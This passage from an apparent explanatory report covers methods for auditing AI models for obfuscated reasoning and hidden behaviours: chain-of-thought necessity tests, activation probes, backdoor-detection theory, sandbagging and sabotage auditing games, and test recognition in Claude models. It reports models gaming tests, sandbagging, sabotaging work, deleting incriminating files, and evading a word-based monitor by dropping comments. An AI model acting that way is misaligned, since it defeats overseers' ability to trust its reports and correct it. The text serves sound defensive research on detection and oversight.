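necessity = (ln p − ln p₀) / −(ln p + ln p₀)

If removing the reasoning lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, necessity is about 0.91. If the probability stays the same, necessity is zero. The score can be misleading when both probabilities are high. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 gives 0.50, although the model would almost always give the same answer without the reasoning. An auditor should therefore report the probabilities too.

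Two similar scores measure what happens after rewording the reasoning and after replacing it with reasoning about an unrelated problem. Together, the three tests should separate several kinds of failure:

| What the model does | No reasoning | Reworded reasoning | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons openly in the text | Answer becomes unlikely | Little change | Answer becomes unlikely |
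| Hides information in the wording | Answer becomes unlikely | Answer becomes unlikely | Answer becomes unlikely |
| Computes silently while writing | Answer becomes unlikely | Little change | Little change |
| Justifies an answer it already has | Little change | Unclear | Unclear |

Liu and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. One version wrote its reasoning in a fixed code, another wrote about a different problem, and the third was given the answer in advance and wrote a justification for it. Each test detected its intended failure, though at different speeds. The rewording signal was clearest early in training and sometimes faded later, so testing only at the end of training could miss it.

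A coding agent's output is harder to score because even an honest agent is unlikely to write the same long patch twice. The auditor can instead let the agent write new patches and compare what the patches do. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use a similar method to detect cheating. They assume that a shortcut takes less work than the real task, so a cheating model should need only a small part of its reasoning to get the reward. They cut the reasoning off at several points, force an answer at each, plot the reward against the share of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

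That area is roughly the average reward over the cuts. Suppose the suspected agent's patches pass 90% of the visible tests whether it keeps 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of its reasoning, for a score of 0.9. An agent that works out the fix step by step might pass 0%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 90%, for a score of 0.28.

In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer to a maths problem. Models learned to write normal-looking reasoning and put a minus sign in front of the result, which a text monitor could hardly notice. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the models gave negative answers from early on. In another experiment, where the problem's ID number revealed the answer, this method reached an F1 score close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for a monitor reading the text. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.)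 On coding problems with a leaked solution, the method scored about 0.6, which is much better than the text monitor's score of less than 0.1 but too low for an audit to rely on this test alone. The method also can't be used if the agent stops writing reasoning, as one small model did.

### Comparing the text with the activations

Editing the reasoning can show that the reasoning doesn't determine the patch, but it can't show what does. The auditor therefore runs a text monitor and a probe on the same episodes and looks for disagreements between them.

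Suppose the text monitor clears 990 of 1,000 episodes, and a probe for shortcuts flags 30 of those. With a false positive rate of 1%, the probe would flag about ten even if all 990 were honest. The other 20 or so need an explanation. Episodes where the text admits to a shortcut show how often the probe catches real cases from this agent, though openly admitted shortcuts may be easier to detect.

A mismatch means less if the probe is only reacting to the code. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a simple classifier that used 22 features of the finished files and no activations had an AUROC of 0.985. Their best detector using activations alone had 0.987, and combining the two gave 0.997. Most of the evidence was therefore visible in the files. The agent's reasoning could still be obfuscated, since a monitor limited to the chain of thought would miss the shortcut, but the developer could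 detect it more easily by checking the files than by reading activations.

A probe that detects the shortcut before the agent has written the relevant code would be stronger evidence, but this is harder to achieve. A quarter of the way through the agent's last turn, the same activation detector had an AUROC of only 0.716 on problems where the agent could not edit the tests. An activation reader might suggest a motive, but it may have inferred that motive from the surrounding code.

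### Confirming a mismatch

The auditor can check whether the agent used a shortcut by changing the tests. Wang and colleagues replaced a leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. Similarly, the auditor could put a wrong expected output into one visible test and rerun the agent. An agent that copies expected outputs into its code will reproduce the error, while one that solves the problem will fail that test or point out that the test is wrong.

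This confirms the behaviour. To confirm the hidden reasoning, the auditor has to change the activations while the agent is thinking. Suppose the agent special-cases the visible tests in 30% of reruns. If suppressing the direction that the probe reads lowers this to 5%, and suppressing random directions of the same size leaves it near 30%, the probe's direction represents a factor in the agent's decision. If the text never mentions that factor, the auditor has found obfuscated reasoning.

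A push that is too strong can also lower the rate by damaging the agent, so the auditor should check that the agent still repairs ordinary bugs. Even if a push changes nothing, the agent may be obfuscating its reasoning.

The auditor can also examine the model's internals to test whether its chain of thought influences its answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measured this influence layer by layer and found that it was often weak or confined to certain layers, even when the written explanation was fluent. Weak influence supports the results of tests that cut or reword the text, but doesn't identify what the model used instead.

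### Comparing checkpoints

If the developer has saved versions of the agent from different points in training, it can look for when the mismatch appeared. Comparing two versions of a model to find what training changed is called model diffing. Liu and colleagues compare each later checkpoint with the model before fine-tuning and express the change in standard deviations:

d = (average score before − average score after) / standard deviation

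If necessity averaged 0.80 before training and 0.60 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 0.25, d would be 0.8. This is a large change for most purposes, but it doesn't show why the reasoning became less necessary.

Wang and colleagues used the untrained model's average score as their threshold for cheating. The score rose sharply when a model began to exploit a loophole and stayed low in a model trained without one. The length of the reasoning changed similarly in both, so a developer watching only length would have missed the difference. The researchers also sorted one model's answers into two clusters by score and asked a language model how the clusters differed. It correctly identified the leaked answer in the problem's ID. An auditor could use this method to find an unsuspected loophole, although a real one would probably be less obvious than one planted by researchers.

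To compare activations, the auditor should run the same recorded episodes through both checkpoints. Because the text is identical, any difference in the activations, or in how well an old feature dictionary reconstructs them, comes from the weights.

All of these comparisons assume that the earlier checkpoint was not already gaming its tests. If it was, the later checkpoint may look no worse, and a threshold based on the earlier one will be too high.

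### Innocent causes of the same signs

Some of these signs also appear in agents that aren't hiding their reasoning. An agent that has learned to reason briefly may use shorthand that the rewording software can't interpret correctly. Rewording then destroys the meaning and changes the patch, just as it would if the notes contained a hidden code. The auditor can ask the agent to write out its notes in full and check whether the expanded version leads to the same patch. This request is similar to the follow-up questions in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Shorthand tends to leave out routine steps of every kind, so a text that is detailed about everything except the shortcut is more suspicious.

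An agent may also write reasoning that it doesn't need. If a bug is easy, the agent can produce the right patch after a few words, and cutting the rest changes nothing. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of cutting the reasoning on problems without loopholes. If the suspected agent scores 0.9 on those as well, its high score is no evidence of cheating. But the developer still can't rely on that reasoning as a record of how the agent reached its patch, so the original safety claim may fail even if the agent didn't cheat.

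A stale probe can produce a mismatch by flagging honest episodes or missing dishonest ones. The auditor can rule this out by comparing the old probe with a retrained one on labelled episodes from the new checkpoint.

Liu and colleagues warn that removing the reasoning or making it irrelevant may hurt the performance of a model trained heavily on one format of reasoning, simply because the model has never seen such an input. Auditors can measure this effect by applying the same edits to honest episodes.

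### Using a detector that training never touched

If the developer used the same text monitor and probes in training, the agent could have learned to evade them, so the audit also needs a detector that was held out from training.

Jiang and colleagues, for example, trained the agent with a penalty from a detector that used only the words in its code and comments. At first this detector worked well, with an AUROC of 0.96 on the agent's passing solutions. By step 240 the AUROC had fallen to 0.14, and 339 of 344 shortcuts received low scores, largely because the agent had stopped writing comments on them. Cheating was back to 46% of the passing solutions. A detector based on activations, which was not used for the penalty, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

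A developer with only the word-based detector would have concluded that the agent had almost stopped cheating. The activation detector worked here, but that doesn't show it would work after every kind of training. The agent had learned to change its wording, which didn't require changing how its activations represented shortcuts.

The detector can also gradually lose its independence from training. If a developer uses it after every training run, changes the training whenever the result is bad, and keeps the first version that passes, the developer has selected for agents the detector misses. The auditor should use the detector rarely and keep its results out of decisions about how to train the next version.

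### Reporting a bound

Even accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. The share of flags that are true is

true share = (recall × rate) / (recall × rate + false positive rate × (1 − rate))

Suppose one episode in 1,000 is bad, and the detector has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 are bad and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 999 honest episodes, so only 80 of its 1,079 flags, about 7%, are correct. A report that the agent was "flagged 1,079 times" would make it look more than ten times worse than it is, since only 100 episodes were bad.

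Following up every flag with an intervention helps remove false flags. If the follow-up confirms 90% of the true flags and wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones, 72 true and about 20 false findings remain, so 78% are true. The recall of the whole procedure falls from 80% to 72%, and the lower figure is what matters in the final report.

Now suppose the auditor draws 300 episodes at random, investigates every flag and confirms none. If the whole procedure has a recall of 80%, it misses a given bad episode one time in five. The highest rate of bad episodes that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing satisfies

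(1 − 0.8 × rate)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives about 1.25%. A shortcut for such cases is 3 / (number of episodes × recall). The agent could therefore be gaming its tests in one episode out of 80, and at the rate of one in 1,000 from the earlier illustration the auditor would usually find nothing at all. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,750 episodes.

Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem. Their first instructions for problems with read-only tests did not suggest a shortcut, and they saw no cheating in 160 attempts. In 4,000 later attempts with similar instructions, they found cheating in about 1%. At that rate, 160 independent attempts would include no cheating about 20% of the time, so the first result was not surprising.

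The calculation assumes that the sample is like the work the agent will do and that the episodes are independent. But shortcuts often cluster in a few tasks. On problems with editable tests, 80% of the successful exploits in the test set came from three of 190 problems, and an auditor whose sample left out those three would have greatly underestimated the cheating. Drawing 300 episodes from 300 tasks is therefore better than drawing them from ten. The bound also depends on recall. If the procedure catches only 40% of this agent's real shortcuts, instead of the 80% measured on model organisms, the bound doubles to 2.5%.

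The developer could then report with 95% confidence that the agent games its tests in fewer than 1.25% of episodes of this kind, assuming the audit catches 80% of such cases. This is more useful than reporting only that the agent passed, because a reader can judge whether the rate is low enough for the intended use and whether the 80% assumption is believable.

### What no detector can guarantee

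It would be convenient to have a detector that provably works on any model, but Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give strong reasons to think that none can exist. They study a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a program f and the distribution its inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
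3. The attacker builds a second program, f*, which gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with f on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

In the example, f is an honest agent, f* is one that games its tests in rare circumstances, and the defender has to recognise an episode in which the agent is doing so. The defender can read the whole program, and would win half the time by guessing.

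If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the programs are. The measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which some program in the class can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The defender's best chance of winning is roughly

1 − constant × VC dimension × ε

and never less than one half. The defender can therefore win reliably if the backdoor affects few enough inputs. It trains new programs on small samples of the suspect's answers and lets them vote. Most samples contain no input on which f and f* disagree, so the new programs behave like f, and the defender raises an alarm if the suspect disagrees with their majority.

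A realistic defender has limited time, but Christiano and colleagues show that it can still win for any class of programs that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It can also win for decision trees of moderate size with evenly distributed inputs. There it only needs to check how many questions the tree asks before answering, because a very rare exception almost always requires a long path, and ordinary inputs seldom take one. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than one chance in a trillion of reaching an endpoint 50 questions deep.

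For general programs, represented as circuits of moderate size, an efficient defender cannot do noticeably better than guessing. The proof relies on two cryptographic assumptions. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient method can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour and similar size. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. To make f*, the attacker removes the part of the key needed to compute the answer for the trigger, stores the opposite answer in its place, and scrambles the result. The defender can inspect every part of the program but can't tell that the stored answer is wrong, because both answers look equally random without the missing part of the key.

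Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a construction, so the theorem doesn't imply that the coding agent's shortcuts are undetectable. It rules out an efficient method that works on every program, but a method could still work well on the networks developers train. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for much shallower circuits, which may be closer to a single pass through a model's layers.

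The positive results don't carry over easily either. The game picks the trigger at random, whereas an agent might cheat precisely when it recognises that nobody is checking. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that training new models to vote on the suspect model's behaviour could reproduce whatever made that model misbehave. Defences that examine the mechanism, like the one for decision trees, look more promising, but few examples exist. Looking for unusual internal activity can fail even for small logical formulas. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula in which every component receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single component.

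The developer can observe training, which gives it an advantage over the defender in the theorem. In the cryptographic construction, anyone with the secret key could easily detect the backdoor, and the Alignment Research Center suggests that records of how a model was trained might serve a similar purpose. For the coding agent, these records would include earlier checkpoints, the training tasks and the rewards for each attempt. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights lacks these records and is much closer to the theorem's defender.

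## How well have audits of model internals done?

To measure how often audits work, researchers have one team plant a hidden behaviour in a model and another team search for it without knowing what it is. Auditors have found many of these behaviours, but mostly by questioning the models and reading their output. Methods that read activations have sometimes given auditors the decisive clue, but they have also raised false alarms, and in one case auditors ignored a correct warning.

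### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known of these tests is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which four human teams investigated a single model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei appears to describe the same exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he writes that interpretability tools helped some of the teams.

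Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four searched the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other hidden behaviours. It also doesn't show how the teams would have judged a harmless model.

Human teams are hard to recruit, and they can't repeat a search once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* therefore tested an automated investigator on a challenge Anthropic had earlier set for human teams. The investigator is a language model that can question the target model and use interpretability tools. In one example, the tools led it to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and further checks confirmed this. According to a summary of the paper, the investigator's success rate was only 13%, rising to 42% when researchers pooled many runs.

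If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, pooling them would give at least one success 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic also built an agent that only holds conversations with the target, hundreds at a time. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. The two agents had different tasks, so their success rates don't show which approach is better.

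### The sandbagging games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test, in which the auditors also had to recognise models that weren't sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute ran it with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were harmless, though two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

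The auditors had the models' weights, transcripts of their tests and a small trusted model for comparison. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, when guessing would have given two or three. They rated each of the harmless models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The rules required high confidence to win, so they probably overstated their certainty, but their ranking was still badly wrong.

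The auditors' expectations caused some of these errors. Yew was a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors thought it was a larger model, wondered why it wasn't more capable, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

The probes had pointed to Cedar, the only model whose deception scores were clearly raised across many tests, at both layers the auditors examined. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Double negatives and repeated answer options set off false alarms in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors had no clean way to correct for this. Maple also looked suspicious, because they had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. When Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set, Maple's raised score disappeared.

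On Oak, the probe scored no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it wasn't. The auditors caught this by telling Oak to underperform. Its test results fell but the probe's score didn't rise, so they disregarded the probe. The white-box evidence was therefore right about one of the two sandbagging models, the one that transcripts and prompting had missed. An auditor who had trusted the white-box evidence more would have done somewhat better, but would still have needed a way to dismiss the false alarms.

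In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained a model on one correct worked answer from a test and checked whether its score on that test jumped. Cedar's scores rose so much that the auditors raised their estimate for it from 25% to 96%. They also stopped suspecting Maple, but they wrongly lowered their estimate for Oak from 93% to 49% because they had no time to train it on the hacking puzzles. Their final score was two out of five.

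Later analysis showed that one worked answer would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 percentage points. But Baobab, a harmless model, also gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the auditors suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging by training may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend such training where developers can supply correct answers.

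### What the auditors could have tried

UK AISI says the study evaluated ten detection methods. Researchers tried several of them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

One method adds random noise to a model's weights, in the hope of disrupting whatever causes the underperformance. The measure is

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

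The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. In earlier tests on models that had simply been told to underperform, it was typically about 2. A method that works very well on an easy model organism can therefore be nearly useless on a harder one.

The researchers also examined Cedar and Oak with sparse autoencoders. Some of the most active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the unmodified model related to refusing unethical requests, although that model hadn't refused anything. The researchers remained divided over whether the autoencoders would have helped.

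### AuditBench

Ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues addressed this by building 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, which it usually doesn't admit to when asked. The behaviours include flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, running as an agent. It could always converse with the target, and in each experiment the researchers gave it one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

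The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the target. The tool that had the target continue plain text outside the usual chat format raised the success rate to 58.0%. The one that had the target write the user's next message gave 53.2%, and the one that forced the opening words of its reply gave 51.6%.

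The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation readers, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which reads a guess at the next token from a middle layer. Their average effect depended on how the target had learned its behaviour and how strongly the researchers had trained it not to confess:

| What the target learned from | Training not to confess | Agent's success rate with white-box tools |
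|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Weaker | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Stayed at about 34% |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Stronger | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Fell by 3.8 points |

Activation readers were among the most useful tools, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit overall. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate the most, to 22.3%.

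In some cases, access to the internals helped more than these averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation reader. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools. For the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped, but having the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs. Many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

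All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so AuditBench gives no false positive rate. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a developer who received ten guesses about a real model, one of them correct, would have a lot of checking to do.

### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues about a behaviour without making the agent any better at finding it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

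In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the agent never called it. When the agent could force the opening words of a reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those. Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool, were also a distraction. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and had a lower overall success rate (30.9%, compared with 35.5%).

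Even a relevant clue may not lead to the right hypothesis. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the behaviour. The auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the cheating.

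Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a more capable agent might use the tools better. But the sandbagging game suggests that the problem isn't limited to weak agents, since experienced researchers also had a correct signal about Cedar and set it aside. Developers should therefore measure the success rate of the whole audit, which can be much lower than the accuracy of a probe or activation reader alone.

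### A blind test of Anthropic's own audit

Most of these planted models are based on open models, but *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. Three variants sabotaged work at Anthropic without trying to hide it, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor. The other two were harmless.

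An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each audit, and a researcher then had two hours to judge all five models. He classified every one correctly. The agent's report and scores identified only one of the three sabotaging models. For the other two, the summaries of individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage, but the agent lost this information when it combined thousands of summaries, many of which described unrelated misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

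The result shows that a competent audit can find open sabotage in a recent model, in this case from transcripts alone, without evidence from activations. But the sample is small, and an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also did not try to behave better when they suspected a test, and developers have turned to activations mainly for models that do try to.

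### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a real frontier model should find, so researchers can only look for worrying representations and test what they do. The most detailed public example is the white-box chapter of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

The researchers compared an early training snapshot with the final model on scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Some of the features whose activity increased most were related to fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text, so the model had apparently become better at recognising artificial situations. Features for harmful AI personas and for attempts to bypass a model's safety training became less active, which suggests that its behaviour had also improved for other reasons.

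They also compared models through their output scores, the numbers that determine how likely each next token is:

amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

If a word scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, setting α to 1 gives it a score of 3. This exaggerates whatever has changed between the two models. In some scenarios Sonnet 4.5 didn't remark that it might be in a test, but the amplified version did, so a tendency to suspect a test may have been present in the scores before it showed in the text.

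Suppressing the internal signs of this suspicion led to harmful actions in up to 8 or 9% of the 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model. It led to only one or a few harmful actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in a test about financial crimes. An earlier snapshot of the model was more sensitive to suppression, and its rate of harmful actions sometimes exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's.

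In the most telling scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could delete files that incriminated it. It refused without mentioning a test, but deleted the files when researchers suppressed one of these representations. An unspoken suspicion that it was being tested may therefore have contributed to its refusal. Anthropic also considers the possibility that the suppression damaged the model's reasoning, since researchers had adjusted its strength by trial and error.

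The researchers used 1,000 ordinary responses from the earlier snapshot to check whether these features matter when nobody interferes with the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, feature activity predicted which ones were harmful slightly better than chance, but it explained only a small part of the variation.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It still judged the model very likely to be among the most trustworthy yet released, because even the altered version of the final model behaved at least about as well as its predecessors. But the finding changed how much the company relied on its tests. It called for more realistic ones and recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of safety evaluations before release.

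### Later Claude models

Anthropic lost confidence in one set of tests because of what Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, without needing evidence from the model's internals. The tests used extreme scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing people for crimes, and the model wrote so often that it recognised them as tests that Anthropic did not report the full results. In an explanation quoted by Willison, the company adds that the model had probably recognised the tests even when it didn't say so.

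Anthropic tracked selected features of Claude Opus 4.5 during part of its reinforcement learning. Features for deception and for recognising tests did not become substantially more active. A feature for storytelling did become substantially more active on scenarios about blackmail and sabotage, perhaps because the model increasingly treated these scenarios as fiction. The researchers also found a feature for "holding back true thoughts" that was active when the model left out information after reading text containing hidden instructions.

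The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.5 for eight days and found no sabotage of research. Without written reasoning, the model mentioned being tested 12.7% of the time, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But it was two to three percentage points more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 when asked to tell evaluations from real use. So a model that mentions being tested less often isn't necessarily worse at recognising tests.

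Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Zvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's recognition of tests made it modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also recognise misuse this way with real users. Zvi objects that it should be possible to find out which interpretation is right.

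He also notes that the suppression reduced voiced suspicion but, by some measures, had little effect on unvoiced suspicion. If the model still recognised the tests internally, a small change in its behaviour is weak evidence that it would behave well when it doesn't recognise them.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview described it as the company's most capable model. According to Rathod (2026), Anthropic's white-box analysis found unspoken suspicion of being tested in about 29% of test transcripts, a rate the company considered low enough, together with other evidence, to keep trusting the tests. In Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, suppressing this suspicion reportedly increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier model. Anthropic described that result as moderately concerning but released the model.

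Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and the model said it suspected a test much more often than earlier models did. Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour so far and says the trend needs close watching.

These findings mostly changed how much weight Anthropic gave its tests, and did not reverse its overall judgement of a model. That is a reasonable use of them, but it allows the company to interpret them favourably each time. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates how often its models recognise that they are being tested. It also points out that most of the automated evaluators come from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

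### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's evidence about GPT-6 Astra comes mainly from the model's chain of thought and actions, and the company uses activation probes only to select traffic for further review. Using probes this way can help catch misbehaviour as it happens, but it can't show whether a model passed a safety test only because it recognised the test, which suppression experiments might show. OpenAI acknowledges that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra, which is consistent with the results of the sandbagging games.

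Google DeepMind has given more precise error rates for its probes on Gemini, but those probes are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, not hidden aims in the model. The company's investigation of the disabled shutdown script didn't use activations.

The three companies' results are hard to compare. Google can report recall because it knows which requests are harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot report recall for hidden aims in their released models, because nobody knows which models, if any, have such aims.

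### What a model can report about itself

Taylor thinks auditors can usually find a hidden goal that the model is aware of, but that flaws it is unaware of are much harder to find. The hard cases include the most difficult sandbagging models.

A plausible reason for this is that a model that can describe its own behaviour must hold a description of it somewhere, and that description can surface in many situations. One of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues tested continued the words "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert backdoors at Anthropic, although nothing in the prompt mentioned sabotage. A model that has only learned to respond differently to certain inputs may contain no such description, so an auditor who doesn't try those inputs has little to find.

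AuditBench provides some support for the idea that models are easier to audit when they are aware of their behaviour. Models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour confessed more readily than those that had learned from examples, and the auditing agent found their behaviours more often. But the tool that worked best on the document-trained models was plain text completion, which resembles the documents they had learned from, and this could explain part of the difference. Awareness also isn't enough on its own. Both kinds of model often confessed before the researchers trained them not to, so they seem to have been aware of their behaviour, but the stronger version of that training still made them harder to audit.

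Cedar is a partial exception to this pattern. However the auditors questioned it, it incriminated itself no more than the harmless models did, but its activations resembled those of a model giving dishonest answers. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it may not have clearly seen itself as underperforming. White-box methods would be most valuable for models like this, whose activations contain a sign of the behaviour that questioning doesn't bring out, though auditors can't count on finding such a sign, as Oak shows.

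### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Researchers normally add them with a short, narrow round of extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes only a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. In one earlier study, an agent that compared activations before and after such training could identify what the training was about much more accurately than agents that only questioned the model. A behaviour that developed gradually over a full training run might not cause such a distinct change, and researchers might have no earlier version of the model without the behaviour to compare.

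Planted behaviours can also be unusually hard to find. In the sandbagging games, the red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about when to do so. A model that developed the behaviour by itself might have to work out which tests to fail and how badly, and a monitor could catch that reasoning in its chain of thought. It probably also would not have a team of researchers trying to mislead its auditors. But it might resist attempts to draw out its full ability, which Cedar and Oak did not.

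These results also may not hold for larger models. AuditBench's main results come from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and both sandbagging models were built on the same base. Frontier models are more capable and recognise tests more often. Treutlein and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using Sonnet 4.5, but their saboteurs did not try to hide.

In one study, Anthropic built a system called CHIVE that finds surprising behaviours nobody had planted in language models and edits the prompts to learn what causes them. Agents then had to predict how each edit would change the model's behaviour. Those with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. The task was to explain visible behaviour rather than find concealed behaviour, but the result suggests that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

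Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on many kinds of model organism, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a future frontier model. Averaged over all tools, their agent found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind and 22.2% on the hardest. If 10% of models had a hidden flaw and the audit raised no false alarms, a model that passed would still have about a 5% chance of being flawed at the higher detection rate and 8% at the lower one.

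## Can a model be built or trained to stay inspectable?

Auditors with full access to a model's internals still miss many of the behaviours that other researchers have planted in the model. Better tools would help, but developers could also make models easier to inspect. Under some proposals, developers would only have to avoid training that disturbs the evidence auditors rely on. Other proposals involve changing the network's design or rewarding it for being readable, but researchers have mostly tested these on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

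### Keeping the evidence out of training

The simplest proposal is for a developer to hide the chain of thought from its graders, keep the readings of its most informative detectors out of the reward, and have its models reason and store notes in text instead of lists of numbers.

OpenAI gives two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to stay informative if training never penalises it. Hiding the reasoning earns no extra reward, and training favours whatever reasoning best helps the model reach a high-reward answer, so the text should contain what the model used, at least on problems it can't solve without writing. The best evidence for leaving reasoning unpenalised is probably Google's small training run, in which the model mentioned fewer of its reward hacks only when its reasoning affected the reward.

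Hiding a model's reasoning from graders does not fully protect it, however. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways training on outputs alone can distort the reasoning. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. Second, the reasoning comes before the answer and influences it, so rewarding the answer can also reinforce the reasoning that led to it. Suppose a coding agent's answers satisfy a safety grader 80% of the time when its reasoning looks clean and 40% of the time when it mentions a shortcut. Although the grader sees only the answers, the agent receives twice as much reward on average when its reasoning looks clean, so training makes such reasoning more common. The paper's two countermeasures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

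*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that models also become harder to monitor when the reward does not match what the developer wants. No rule about what graders may see would prevent that. Restraint in training does not guarantee readable text either. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* notes that GPT-5 has produced illegible gibberish in its chain of thought.

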